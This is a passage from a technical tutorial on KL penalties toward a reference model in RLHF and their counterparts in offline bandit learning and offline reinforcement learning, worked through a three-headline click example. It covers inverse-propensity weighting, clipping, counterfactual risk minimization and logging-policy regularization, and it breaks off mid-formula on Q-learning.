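# KL penalties toward a reference model and their counterparts in offline learning

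## Learning a policy from data that another policy collected

A KL penalty toward a reference model is a term in the training objective that grows as the model being trained moves away from a fixed earlier model. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers of language models use the penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they train a model to produce responses that people prefer. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that most implementations as of 2026 include it. Related constraints appear in three other areas. Researchers who use logs from search engines and advertising systems to train a new system keep it near the old one. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns a controller or a treatment rule only from recorded experience, often keeps the new policy near the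 one that produced the recordings. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on human comparisons and builds the reference model into the loss function, without a separate penalty term.

All four methods share the difficulty of having to choose a policy from data that a different policy may have collected. A policy is a rule that gives every action a probability in every context. In a recommender system, the context might be a visitor and the action an article. For a language model, the context is a prompt and the action is a complete response. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) defends treating a complete response as one action on the ground that the tokens written so far make up the whole state and adding a token has no random consequences.

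### Logged bandit feedback

The simplest data of this kind are the logs of a system that acted once in each context and recorded the result. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) represents each record as the context, the action, the loss that followed (a reward with its sign reversed), and the probability with which the system chose that action. The policy that produced the log is called the logging policy. Feedback on only the chosen action is called bandit feedback, after the one-armed bandit, because a gambler who plays one machine learns what that machine pays and nothing about the others.

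In supervised learning, a labelled example determines the loss of every possible prediction. A log records rewards only for the actions the system took, so it can't show, for example, whether a user would have clicked on an advertisement that wasn't displayed. Swaminathan and Joachims call such a log biased, because the old system's favored actions are overrepresented, and incomplete, because the other rewards are missing. A learner that knows the probabilities with which the old system chose its actions can correct the bias by reweighting the records, but reweighting can't supply the missing rewards. If the logging policy gives some actions zero probability, one can easily construct problems in which learning stays suboptimal however much data is logged. Companies therefore often compare a few candidate systems by running each on live traffic in A/B tests, and a method that didn't need these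 tests would be useful.

Suppose a website can show one of three headlines, A, B or C, to visitors of a single type, so there is one context and three actions. The reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. In a log of 100 visits, C appears once, and that visitor happens to click.

| Action | Logging probability | Times logged | Clicks | Estimated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 70 | 28 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
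| B | 0.29 | 29 | 20 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

B got 20 clicks in 29 displays, a rate of 0.69, rounded to 0.7. The learner has access to everything in the table except the last column. The logging policy averages 0.70 × 0.4 + 0.29 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.484 clicks per visit. Always showing B would average 0.7, the most any policy can get.

### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

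A greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimated reward. Here that action is C, and the resulting policy is worth 0.1, about a fifth of what the logging policy earned.

The average for C is unbiased. Over many logs that contain C once, it would be 1.0 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. Choosing the option with the highest average introduces the bias. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the best estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. This follows from the inequality E[max X_a] ≥ max E[X_a], which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents as maximization bias. If three options are all truly worth zero and each one's estimate has independent standard normal noise, the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

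*Valuing Winners* (2026), on choosing among treatments after a randomized experiment, separates several quantities that are easy to confuse. In the headline example, the winning estimate exceeds the true rate of the best action, B, by 0.3 and the true rate of the chosen action by 0.9. The chosen action therefore gets 0.6 fewer clicks per visit than B. This difference is the regret, and it is what matters to the website. If the action with an inflated estimate really is the best, the website gets fewer clicks than it expected but loses nothing by choosing that action.

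Actions that appear rarely in the log cause most of the overestimation. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) gives an upper bound on the average bias of the highest of M estimates, which is the square root of the product of (M − 1)/M and the sum of their variances. With the counts in the table, the variances are about 0.003 for A, 0.007 for B and 0.09 for C. The bound is therefore 0.26, and C accounts for nearly nine tenths of the sum. The bound is loose here, since the actual average bias is about 0.03 because the single display of C draws no click nine times in ten. The log in the table is unlucky, as only 3.7 percent of 100-visit logs show C exactly once and record a click on it. But a site with a thousand such contexts would have about 37 such logs, and a greedy policy would show C in all of those contexts.

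Choosing the action with the highest average reward in the log can fail even when the log has plenty of data on the best action. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, describe a bandit whose best arm always gives a reward of 1/2 and fills most of the log, while the other arms give 1 with probability 1/4 and appear rarely. If one of the rare arms is drawn only once and gives 1, its average is 1, so it is chosen over the best arm. They also prove that for any ε below 0.3 and any log size of at least 500 records, there is a bandit problem in which the logging policy picks the best arm at least 91 percent of the time, yet choosing the highest average still loses at least ε in expected reward.

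A model of the wrong form can also produce overestimates, even without sampling noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case with randomized historical data, an accurate fitted model and a held-out sample. The optimized treatment has a true outcome of zero, but its estimated outcome is at least half of the best achievable. This happens because the model is accurate on average over the historical treatments, and optimization picks a treatment for which it is inaccurate. In the headline example, showing C a few hundred more times would correct the estimate, but more data of the same kind may not correct a misspecified model. This matters for RLHF because the reward there is the output of a fitted model.

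### Trajectories and comparisons

Offline reinforcement learning deals with sequential decisions, modeled as a Markov decision process. The process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward, and a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions in this process. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the offline problem as finding the best policy from a static set of transitions (state, action, next state, reward), without collecting more. The policy that produced the transitions is called the behavior policy, another name for the logging policy. A contextual bandit is the special case γ = 0, where only the immediate reward counts.

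To beat the behavior policy, a new policy must act differently somewhere, so learning it requires estimating what would happen under courses of action that the data do not contain. Levine and colleagues call the resulting mismatch distributional shift and give two causes: the new policy visits different states, and maximizing the estimated return itself causes shift. Errors then accumulate over the sequence of steps, and they show that this can happen even when every recorded state is labeled with the correct action. A policy fitted to those labels with error rate ε can make a number of mistakes that grows like H²ε over H steps, because one mistake may lead to states unlike any in the data, where more mistakes follow. If the learner can collect new labels in the states its own actions reach, the number grows only like Hε.

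Overestimating the value of a later step also inflates the estimated values of the steps before it. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning*, one action ends the episode with reward 0, and the other leads to a state with many further actions, whose rewards average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. Some of these further actions look good by chance, so the learner values that state above 0 and chooses the action that leads to it. In the classical offline problem, nothing corrects such an error later, because the learned policy is deployed without further training. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason conservatism about actions outside the data became the field's dominant design principle.

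RLHF usually starts from yet another kind of record. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, distinguish absolute ratings, such as scores from 1 to 5, from comparisons between two responses. Researchers generally believe that people find comparisons easier to give, but the reward itself does not appear in them. A preference dataset consists of triples (x, y⁺, y⁻): a prompt, the response that the annotator preferred, and the one that the annotator rejected. To get from choices to rewards, most work assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a hidden reward r*(x, y), and the probability that an annotator prefers y¹ to y² is

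P(y¹ ≻ y² | x) = exp r*(x, y¹) / [exp r*(x, y¹) + exp r*(x, y²)].

Adding the same constant to both rewards leaves this probability unchanged, so comparisons can show how rewards for a prompt differ but not their overall level. If the click rates of the three headlines served as rewards, annotators would prefer B to A with probability 0.57 and B to C with probability 0.65. As Song and colleagues note, the model also cannot represent circular preferences, so no set of rewards fits a population that favors y¹ over y², y² over y³ and y³ over y¹.

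A reward model is a function fitted to such triples by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If each response had its own free parameter, a response that won its only comparison would correspond to C's single click. The likelihood would keep rising as that response's reward grew, so the fit would have no finite solution unless something bounded the reward.

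### Divergence and coverage

For a policy π and a reference policy π_ref in a single context, the KL divergence is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

with natural logarithms. It is the average of the log ratio over actions drawn from π. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies agree, but it is no true distance, since swapping the two policies changes the value. Work on language models calls KL(π‖π_ref) the reverse KL. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over actions drawn from the reference policy. The difference has a practical side, which Song and colleagues stress: estimating the reverse KL takes fresh samples from the model in training, whereas samples from the reference policy are enough for the forward KL.

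A policy that never shows C and keeps A and B in their old proportion has a reverse KL of only 0.01 from the logging policy, because A and B each become about 1 percent more likely. Its forward KL is infinite, because the logging policy sometimes shows C and the new policy never does. The greedy policy, which always shows C, has a reverse KL of log(1/0.01) = 4.6, and its forward KL is also infinite.

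The coverage ratio of π is the maximum of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over contexts and actions, whereas KL averages the log of that ratio. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, define coverage both for the optimal policy alone (single-policy concentrability) and as the largest value over all policies in the class (all-policy concentrability). In the headline example, always showing B has a ratio of 1/0.29, about 3.4, and always showing C has a ratio of 100. The log therefore covers the best policy well but the class of all policies badly. The greedy learner had good data on B, but it failed because a badly covered alternative had a higher estimated value by chance.

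*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that, in sequential problems, if the optimal policy has a finite ratio, a number of samples proportional to that ratio is enough to learn a near-optimal policy. It also reports that if the ratio is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the behavior policy. This second claim can hold only as a worst case, because Rashidinejad and colleagues give a bandit algorithm that nearly matches any action the data cover. For example, a website that had never run its best headline could still switch from its old mixture of headlines to the best one it had run.

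The ratio can be large even when the divergence is small. Raising C's probability from 0.01 to 0.10, while lowering A's and B's proportionally, gives a reverse KL of only 0.14 but a ratio of 10. Song and colleagues warn that the ratio can be exponentially large in the divergence. They therefore use an intermediate condition, which requires good coverage only for policies within a given reverse KL of the reference policy.

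All these ratios describe the data only if the reference policy produced the data. Zhao, Ji and colleagues assume that it did. In RLHF, according to Lambert, the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model that training starts from, and the responses that annotators compared may have come from another source.

### The solution of the reverse-KL objective

One objective recurs in much of this work. In each context, it rewards a policy for its expected reward and charges it for its reverse KL:

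J(π) = E_{y∼π}[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

The number β > 0 is the weight on the penalty (papers that write η, or speak of an inverse temperature, mean 1/β). The best policy has a closed form, which Lambert derives in a few steps. Written as a single sum, the objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) { r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] }.

Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of

Σ_y π(y) { log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − r(y)/β }.

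Because r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the first logarithm:

Σ_y π(y) log{ π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] }.

This would be a KL divergence if the terms in the denominator summed to 1 over all actions. Let Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) be their actual sum, and define π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, which is a proper distribution. Putting Z π*(y) in the denominator gives

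KL(π‖π*) − log Z.

Z does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only at π = π*. The maximizer of J is therefore

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

This operation, which statisticians call exponential tilting, multiplies each action's reference probability by a factor that grows with the action's reward. The derivation assumes that π can be any distribution. A neural network trained for a finite number of steps only approximates the solution. A forward-KL penalty has a different solution.

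With β = 1, the estimated rewards from the table and the logging policy as reference, the unnormalized weights are 0.70 × e^0.4 = 1.044 for A, 0.29 × e^0.7 = 0.584 for B and 0.01 × e^1.0 = 0.027 for C. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.63, 0.35 and 0.016. This policy's true expected reward is 0.50, a little above the logging policy's 0.484 and well above the greedy policy's 0.1. The estimate for C is as wrong as before, but it now raises C's probability only from 0.01 to 0.016, whereas the greedy rule raised it to 1. A smaller β would give all the estimates more influence, including the wrong one.

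By the formula, an action with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability, whatever its estimated reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then Z is at least 1, so the ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y) cannot exceed exp(1/β). The penalty therefore limits the coverage ratio of π*, although a bound on KL alone would not.

The derivation takes the reward, β and the direction of the divergence as given. For each of the four constraints, it doesn't establish what justifies the constraint's strength and direction, or which error the constraint guards against. That error could be noise from limited data (as with C), faults in a fitted reward model, or value errors that build up along a trajectory.

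## Logging-policy regularizers in counterfactual bandit learning

The greedy learner in the headline example chose C because of a single click. Researchers on logged bandit feedback treat that mistake as a problem of variance. Logged data gives an accurate estimate of a policy's value when the policy resembles the logging policy, but the estimate gets noisier as the policy shifts toward actions that the logging policy rarely took. Their regularizers keep the learned policy close enough to the logging policy to avoid very noisy estimates.

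### Inverse-propensity estimation

Suppose the logging policy π₀ produced n records, and a website wants to know what another policy π would have earned. It can multiply each recorded reward by the importance weight w = π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) and take the average:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ.

This is the inverse-propensity estimator, where "propensity" means the logging probability π₀(a|x). It is unbiased if π₀ gives positive probability to every action that π can take, because the logging probability cancels:

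E_{a∼π₀}[w r] = Σ_a π₀(a) [π(a)/π₀(a)] r(a) = Σ_a π(a) r(a).

For a policy that always shows C, the weight is 1/0.01 = 100 on the one display of C and 0 on the other 99 visits. The one click on C therefore counts as 100, and the estimated value is 100 × 1/100 = 1.0. For a policy that always shows B, each of the 20 clicks counts as 3.4, and the estimate is 0.69.

The records are independent, so the variance of the estimate is

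Var V̂(π) = (1/n) { E_{π₀}[w²r²] − V(π)² },

where V(π) is the true value. With rewards between 0 and 1, V(π)² is at most 1, so only the second moment E[w²r²] can become large. For a policy that always shows one headline, it equals the true click rate divided by the logging probability: 0.57 for A, 2.4 for B and 10 for C. With 100 records, the standard deviations of the three estimates are 0.06, 0.14 and 0.32. The one for C is three times the click rate that the website is trying to estimate.

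Such records are hard to avoid. Ma, Wang and Narayanaswamy (2019) point out in *Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning* that an action with a probability of 1 percent appears at least once in 63 percent of logs with 100 records. They also used a public data set of 21 million examples from the advertising company Criteo to evaluate a policy that picks advertisements uniformly at random. Their estimate of the click rate was 44.7 ± 2.1 per 10,000 on the test data, but 52.6 ± 18.7 on the training data, which contained the record with the largest weight, about 49,000. The weights had such a heavy tail that their variance appeared to be infinite, in which case the usual confidence intervals are invalid.

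### Clipping and self-normalization

Clipping replaces every weight above a limit M with M. With M = 10, the estimate for always showing C falls from 1.0 to 0.1, while the estimate for B stays at 0.69, so the learner picks B. But clipping also biases the estimates. Over many logs, the clipped estimate for C would average 0.01, a tenth of C's true value. When rewards are never negative, clipping can only lower an estimate, which makes it a crude form of pessimism.

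The limit M on the weights can change which policy wins. Swaminathan and Joachims suggest, as a rule of thumb, the ratio of the largest logging probability to the smallest. That ratio is 70 in the headline log, and C's estimate is then 0.70, still just above B's 0.69. In their experiments they instead used the ratio of the 90th to the 10th percentile of the recorded probabilities. That gives M = 2.4 here, and B wins easily. A limit that is far too low clips every weight, which makes all policies look equally good.

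The sign of the feedback also matters. About 37 percent of 100-visit logs contain no display of C. With such a log, the policy of always showing C gets an estimated reward of 0, the worst possible. If the website instead recorded a loss of 1 for each visit without a click, the same policy would get an estimated loss of 0, the best possible. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore rescale all losses to lie between −1 and 0, which is equivalent to using rewards between 0 and 1.

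Even with the right sign, a learner can exploit the importance weights. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, call this propensity overfitting. Their example has k contexts and k actions, and the logging policy chooses actions uniformly at random. The reward is 2 for the action that matches the context and 1 for any other. If no context occurs twice in the log, some policy chooses the logged action in every recorded context. Every record then has weight k, so the policy's estimated value is at least k, although no policy has an expected reward above 2.

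The average weight reveals the fault, because its expected value is 1 for every policy and here it is k. The self-normalized estimator divides by the sum of the weights:

V̂_SN(π) = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

The self-normalized estimate is a weighted average of recorded rewards, so it always lies within their range. It is biased in small samples but converges to the true value. In the headline log, self-normalization doesn't change the estimate for C, because the average weight for always showing C is already 1. If C had appeared twice and drawn two clicks, the ordinary estimate would be 2.0 and the self-normalized one 1.0. Self-normalization corrects for how often C happened to appear, but not for chance variation in its clicks, so the learning algorithm that Swaminathan and Joachims built on this estimator keeps a separate penalty for variance.

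### Counterfactual risk minimization

That penalty comes from their earlier paper, where Swaminathan and Joachims look for the policy with the best guaranteed value instead of the best estimated value. Stated for rewards, their bound holds with probability at least 1 − γ for every policy in the class at once:

V(π) ≥ V̂_M(π) − √[18 S²(π) Q/n] − 15MQ/(n − 1).

Here V̂_M is the clipped estimate, S²(π) is the sample variance of the clipped terms wᵢrᵢ, and Q grows with the logarithm of the size of the policy class. Because the bound covers all policies simultaneously, it still holds for the one that optimization selects. The last term is the same for every policy, so they drop it, replace the remaining constants with a tunable λ, and maximize

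V̂_M(π) − λ √[S²(π)/n].

They call this principle counterfactual risk minimization. In the headline log, with λ = 1 and no clipping, always showing C scores 1.0 − 1.0 = 0. Always showing B scores 0.69 − 0.14 = 0.55, and always showing A scores 0.34. The best mixture under this objective shows B 93 percent of the time and C 7 percent, and its true value is 0.66.

Their algorithm, Policy Optimizer for Exponential Models (POEM), applies the principle to softmax policies, which give each action a probability proportional to the exponential of a linear score. Stochastic gradient descent requires an objective that is a sum of one term per record, but the standard deviation depends on all the records together. At the start of each pass through the data, POEM therefore replaces the standard deviation with an upper bound that is a sum over records of terms in wᵢrᵢ and its square.

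To test POEM, Swaminathan and Joachims turned four labelled data sets into bandit logs. A logging policy trained on 5 percent of the data assigned labels to each item, and the learner saw only how many of those labels were wrong. On the data set where the penalty helped batch training most, the logging policy made 3.45 errors per item, plain clipped weighting made 2.81, POEM made 2.20, and a model trained on the full labels made 1.19. On another data set, POEM made 0.918 errors per item and clipped weighting 0.921, but over ten runs POEM was significantly better on all four data sets. When the logging policy was nearly deterministic, POEM did only as well as always taking that policy's most probable choices.

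The variance penalty can fail because it is computed from the same scarce records as the estimate. If C's only display had drawn no click, every term wᵢrᵢ for always showing C would be 0 and so would the sample variance, although the true variance would be as large as before. A policy that avoids all the logged actions also has an estimated variance of 0, and it is optimal when λ is large enough. A penalty on the distance from the logging policy doesn't have this defect.

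### The logging policy as a prior

London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, derive such a penalty from PAC-Bayesian theory. This theory bounds the error of a learner that chooses a distribution Q after seeing the data, then draws a hypothesis from it at random. The bound depends on the KL divergence of Q from a prior distribution P, which the analyst must fix without looking at the data.

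In this setting, a hypothesis h is a rule that assigns one action to each context. Drawing h from Q and then taking the action h(x) produces a stochastic policy π_Q, which takes action a with probability Pr_{h∼Q}[h(x) = a]. The prior must not depend on the log, but it can be the logging policy that generated the log.

They define the risk R as 1 minus the expected reward, and estimate it with a slightly different form of clipping, in which a floor τ replaces any smaller logging probability:

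R̂_τ(π) = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ π(aᵢ|xᵢ)/max{π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ), τ}.

For one hypothesis and one record, the quantity 1 − τr·1{h(x) = a}/max{π₀(a|x), τ} lies between 0 and 1, so a standard PAC-Bayesian bound for losses in that range applies to it. Dividing by τ turns the result into a bound on the risk itself. With K = KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ), the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all Q at once:

R(π_Q) ≤ R̂_τ(π_Q) + √{ 2[R̂_τ(π_Q) − 1 + 1/τ] K / [τ(n − 1)] } + 2K/[τ(n − 1)].

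To make this usable, London and Sandler choose a particular family of distributions. A hypothesis takes the action with the highest score, where the score is a linear function of the features plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution. With fixed linear weights, this noise reproduces a softmax policy exactly. Under Q the weights are Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². Under P they are Gaussian with mean μ₀, the parameters of the logging policy, and variance σ₀². The noise is the same in both and drops out of the divergence. For d weights and σ² ≤ σ₀², this leaves

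KL(Q‖P) ≤ ‖μ − μ₀‖²/(2σ₀²) + (d/2) ln(σ₀²/σ²).

Only the squared distance depends on μ. The square root in the risk bound is the geometric mean of two quantities, and replacing it with their arithmetic mean gives a simple upper bound. For fixed variances, minimizing that bound amounts to minimizing

R̂_τ + λ‖μ − μ₀‖²,

where λ stands for 1/[σ₀²τ(n − 1)] and so shrinks as the log grows. London and Sandler call this logging policy regularization. Ordinary L2 regularization, which penalizes λ‖μ‖², is the special case μ₀ = 0, where the prior chooses actions uniformly at random.

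In the headline example, with one parameter per headline, no clipping and λ = 0.1, the resulting policy shows A, B and C with probabilities 0.54, 0.45 and 0.011, and its value is 0.53. B's probability has risen from 0.29, while C's has barely moved from 0.01. This is because, in a softmax policy, a small change in an action's parameter changes the estimated reward in proportion to the action's current probability. C's probability is so low that moving its parameter further would add less to the estimated reward than to the penalty.

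The KL divergence in this theory is between distributions over hypotheses. The divergence between the resulting action distributions is no larger, because the action is a function of the hypothesis, and applying the same function to draws from two distributions can't increase the divergence between them. The action divergence can be much smaller. For example, with σ₀ = σ = 1, adding 1 to all three headline parameters produces a divergence of 1.5 between the distributions over hypotheses, but it leaves every action probability unchanged, so the divergence between the two policies is 0. The gap also grows with the number of contexts if each context has its own parameters, because the divergence between the hypothesis distributions adds up over contexts, whereas a penalty on action probabilities usually averages over them. The squared-distance penalty can therefore be far stricter than a KL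 penalty on actions, and its size depends on how the designer parameterizes the policy.

The theory supplies the form of the penalty, but the bound is too loose to certify a policy in the paper's own experiments. With 59,000 records, τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term exceeds 2 even if Q equals P, although the risk can never exceed 1.

### Tests of logging policy regularization

London and Sandler tested the penalty on two labelled image datasets, Fashion-MNIST (clothing in 10 categories) and CIFAR-100 (objects in 100 categories). They trained a softmax logging policy on 1,000 labelled images. This policy picked a label for each remaining training image and received a reward of 1 if the label was right. They repeated the procedure ten times and chose λ by cross-validation. IPS-LPR is the objective above. WNLL-LPR replaces each probability π(aᵢ|xᵢ) in the estimate with its logarithm,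 which makes the problem convex. The table gives the expected reward on test images, which is the probability that the policy picks the correct label.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.512 | 0.377 |
| L2 regularization | 0.778 | 0.348 |
| POEM | 0.806 | 0.334 |
| IPS-LPR | 0.796 | 0.555 |
| WNLL-LPR | 0.798 | 0.614 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the differences between POEM and the two new methods were not statistically significant, though POEM took about 25 percent longer to train than IPS-LPR. On CIFAR-100, POEM and L2 regularization performed worse than the logging policy, while both new methods performed much better than it.

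Lower variance may not fully explain that gap. The logging policy was trained on true labels, which were not available to the other learners, and μ₀ carries that information into the new policy. London and Sandler give two reasons for staying close to the logging policy, that it protects against overfitting and that the logging policy is a good starting point, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

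The value of the prior depends on how good the logging policy is. As they made the logging policy more uniform, the advantage over L2 regularization disappeared. They report, without giving figures, that their penalty did worse than L2 when the logging policy was worse than uniform. They consider this case unlikely in practice, since a company could deploy the uniform policy instead.

If a website no longer has the parameters of its old system, London and Sandler fit a softmax policy to the logged actions, ignoring the rewards, and use its parameters as μ₀. Using the fitted parameters lowered the expected reward of IPS-LPR on CIFAR-100 only from 0.555 to 0.546. However, the method still used the recorded probabilities to reweight the rewards, and London and Sandler offer no guarantee if those are missing too.

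### Imitation as a regularizer

Ma and colleagues designed a method for logs without probabilities. Because log w never exceeds w − 1, the average of rᵢ log wᵢ is a lower bound on the estimated improvement over the logging policy, (1/n) Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1)rᵢ, as long as rewards are not negative. To this bound they add an imitation term, ε times the average of log wᵢ. The negative of that average estimates KL(π₀‖π), the forward KL, since the records are draws from the logging policy. The logarithm splits log wᵢ into log π(aᵢ|xᵢ) and a part that doesn't involve π, so the whole problem reduces to maximizing

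Σᵢ (rᵢ + ε) log π(aᵢ|xᵢ).

The logging probabilities no longer appear, which leaves an ordinary classifier that predicts the logged action and gives more weight to records with high rewards.

The link to variance comes from a Taylor expansion. Near w = 1, −log w is approximately −(w − 1) + ½(w − 1)². The average of w − 1 under the logging policy is zero, which leaves

KL(π₀‖π) ≈ ½ E_{π₀}[(w − 1)²].

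With rewards between 0 and 1, the variance of the estimated improvement is at most E[(w − 1)²]/n, which is approximately 2KL(π₀‖π)/n. Penalizing the divergence therefore limits the variance. Unlike the variance penalty in POEM, it does not require estimating the policy's value first.

The approximation is good only when all the weights are near 1, and it fails first for rare actions. If a policy raises C's probability from 0.01 to 0.10 and lowers the others in proportion, KL(π₀‖π) is 0.07, but ½E[(w − 1)²] is 0.41. Ma and colleagues prove a bound that includes an extra constant for the remainder of the expansion, and in cases like this one the remainder is most of the total.

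In the headline log, the exact solution gives each headline a probability proportional to its clicks plus ε times its displays. With ε = 0, the policy shows A, B and C with probabilities 0.57, 0.41 and 0.02 and has a value of 0.52. With ε = 1, it moves closer to the logging policy and its value falls to 0.49. C gains little probability in either case because its one click now counts only once. But A also gets more probability than B because it has 28 clicks to B's 20, although the website showed B less than half as often. Ma and colleagues suggest taking the most probable action after training, since the best policy in a stable environment is often deterministic. Here that action is A, whose click rate of 0.4 is lower than the logging policy's. When the log contains probabilities, Ma and colleagues use a tighter bound, which replaces log w with w − 1 wherever w is below 1. Without the imitation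 term, this bound gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.475, 0.50 and 0.025, so the most probable action is B.

The results on the Criteo data are modest. The 95 percent interval for the click rate was 53.3 to 53.7 per 10,000 for the logging policy and 53.1 to 55.2 for the deterministic version of the method. A deterministic policy trained by imitation alone, without click data, had an interval of 53.0 to 55.1.

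### Detecting hidden influences on the logging policy

If the log contains probabilities, the imitation term can also be used to check whether the learner can represent the logging policy. A learner that can represent it can bring KL(π₀‖π) down to zero, so a lowest achievable value well above zero means that the logging policy depends on something the learner lacks.

Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known kidney stone dataset. Surgery cured 93 percent of patients with small stones and 73 percent of those with large ones, compared with 87 and 69 percent for a less invasive puncture. Yet surgery looks worse in the pooled data, at 78 percent against 83, because doctors performed it mostly on patients with large stones. Stone size is a confounder, since it influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Doctors chose surgery for about 24 percent of small stones and 77 percent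 of large ones. If a learner doesn't see stone size, its best imitation is to choose each treatment half the time, which leaves a divergence of about 0.14 from the doctors' policy. Weighting by the recorded probabilities gives surgery an estimated cure rate of 83.3 percent, which is correct for the whole group of patients, even though the learner doesn't see stone size.

A positive remainder can result from hidden variables or from a model that is too restricted. On a data set of handwritten digits with no hidden variables, a deliberately restricted model left a divergence of 0.60, compared with 0.02 for an adequate one. On the Criteo data the remainder was 0.40, and a more complex model reduced it only to 0.35. Ma and colleagues concluded that the published features omit something the company's system had used, and report that the creators of the data set confirmed this.

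### Comparing weight corrections under one bound

Later methods shrink the weights more smoothly than clipping does. Exponential smoothing divides π(a|x) by π₀(a|x) raised to a power α below 1, and implicit exploration divides it by π₀(a|x) + γ. For a policy that always shows C, a clipping floor of τ = 0.1, a power of α = 0.5 and a constant of γ = 0.09 all reduce the weight from 100 to 10. For a policy that always shows B, the floor leaves the weight at 3.4, while smoothing reduces it to 1.9 and implicit exploration reduces it to 2.6.

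Earlier papers had usually introduced a new correction together with a new penalty, so it was unclear which had improved the results. *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning* (Aouali, Brunel and colleagues, 2024) derives one bound that covers all these corrections. It contains the divergence from the prior, the bias that the correction introduces and the second moment of the corrected weights. The bound is two-sided, so it limits both overestimation and underestimation. A one-sided guarantee can be useless for choosing a policy, because an estimator that gives every policy a reward of 0 never overestimates anything. With a two-sided bound, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most twice the bound's width at the best policy. The log therefore needs to cover only that policy well, as it does B in the headline example.

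In tests on images of handwritten digits and clothing, clipping, smoothing and implicit exploration performed about equally well when all used the same penalty. Aouali and colleagues concluded that gains once credited to exponential smoothing may have come from the penalty used with it. They also tried a practical objective with separate terms for bias, variance and the squared distance ‖θ − θ₀‖² from the logging policy's parameters. It performed identically to London and Sandler's objective, which has only the distance term. The tests covered only small problems with linear softmax policies, and Aouali and colleagues list recommender systems with many actions as still to be tested.

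They also describe a penalty by Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins that involves neither rewards nor parameters. It is the average over contexts of Σ_a π(a|x)/π₀(a|x). For a policy that always shows one headline, this is the coverage ratio, 3.4 for B and 100 for C. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty is an upper bound on E[w²r²], so it limits the variance directly. Unlike the variance that POEM estimates, it doesn't depend on whether C's single display drew a click.

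### Safe ranking

In search engines and recommender systems, the action is usually a whole ranking. Ten documents have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so almost every order is at least as rare in the log as C. Penalties that compare the probabilities of complete rankings also treat two lists as entirely different actions even when they differ only in the order of the last two documents.

Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke proposed a different measure in *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization* (2023). It compares two policies by how they distribute exposure, the attention that documents receive because of their positions. Swapping the last two documents barely changes the exposure, so the penalty is small. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, derives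 the penalty from a lower bound on the true quality of the ranking. When data is scarce or variance is high, the learned policy ranks much like the logging policy. The thesis reports that the method needed 89 to 97 percent fewer user interactions than a leading inverse-propensity method to match the system already in use. Safety here means a low risk of doing worse than that system, so the protection is of little use if that system ranks poorly.

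## Behavior regularization in offline reinforcement learning

In the headline example, C's single click distorted only the choice among three headlines. If the website makes several decisions during a visit, the same click can also distort the earlier ones, because an overestimate at a later step raises the estimates for the steps before it. Behavior regularization keeps the learned policy close to the behavior policy, mainly to limit this effect.

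### Bootstrapping error

Suppose visitors first reach a front page, where the website can either show a quiz or pass them on to the headline page. The quiz ends the visit and earns an average reward of 0.65. Passing a visitor on earns nothing until the visitor clicks a headline. The log contains many examples of both choices. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, passing a visitor on is worth at most 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the quiz is slightly better.

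Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the discounted reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It fits Q(s, a) to the target

r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′),

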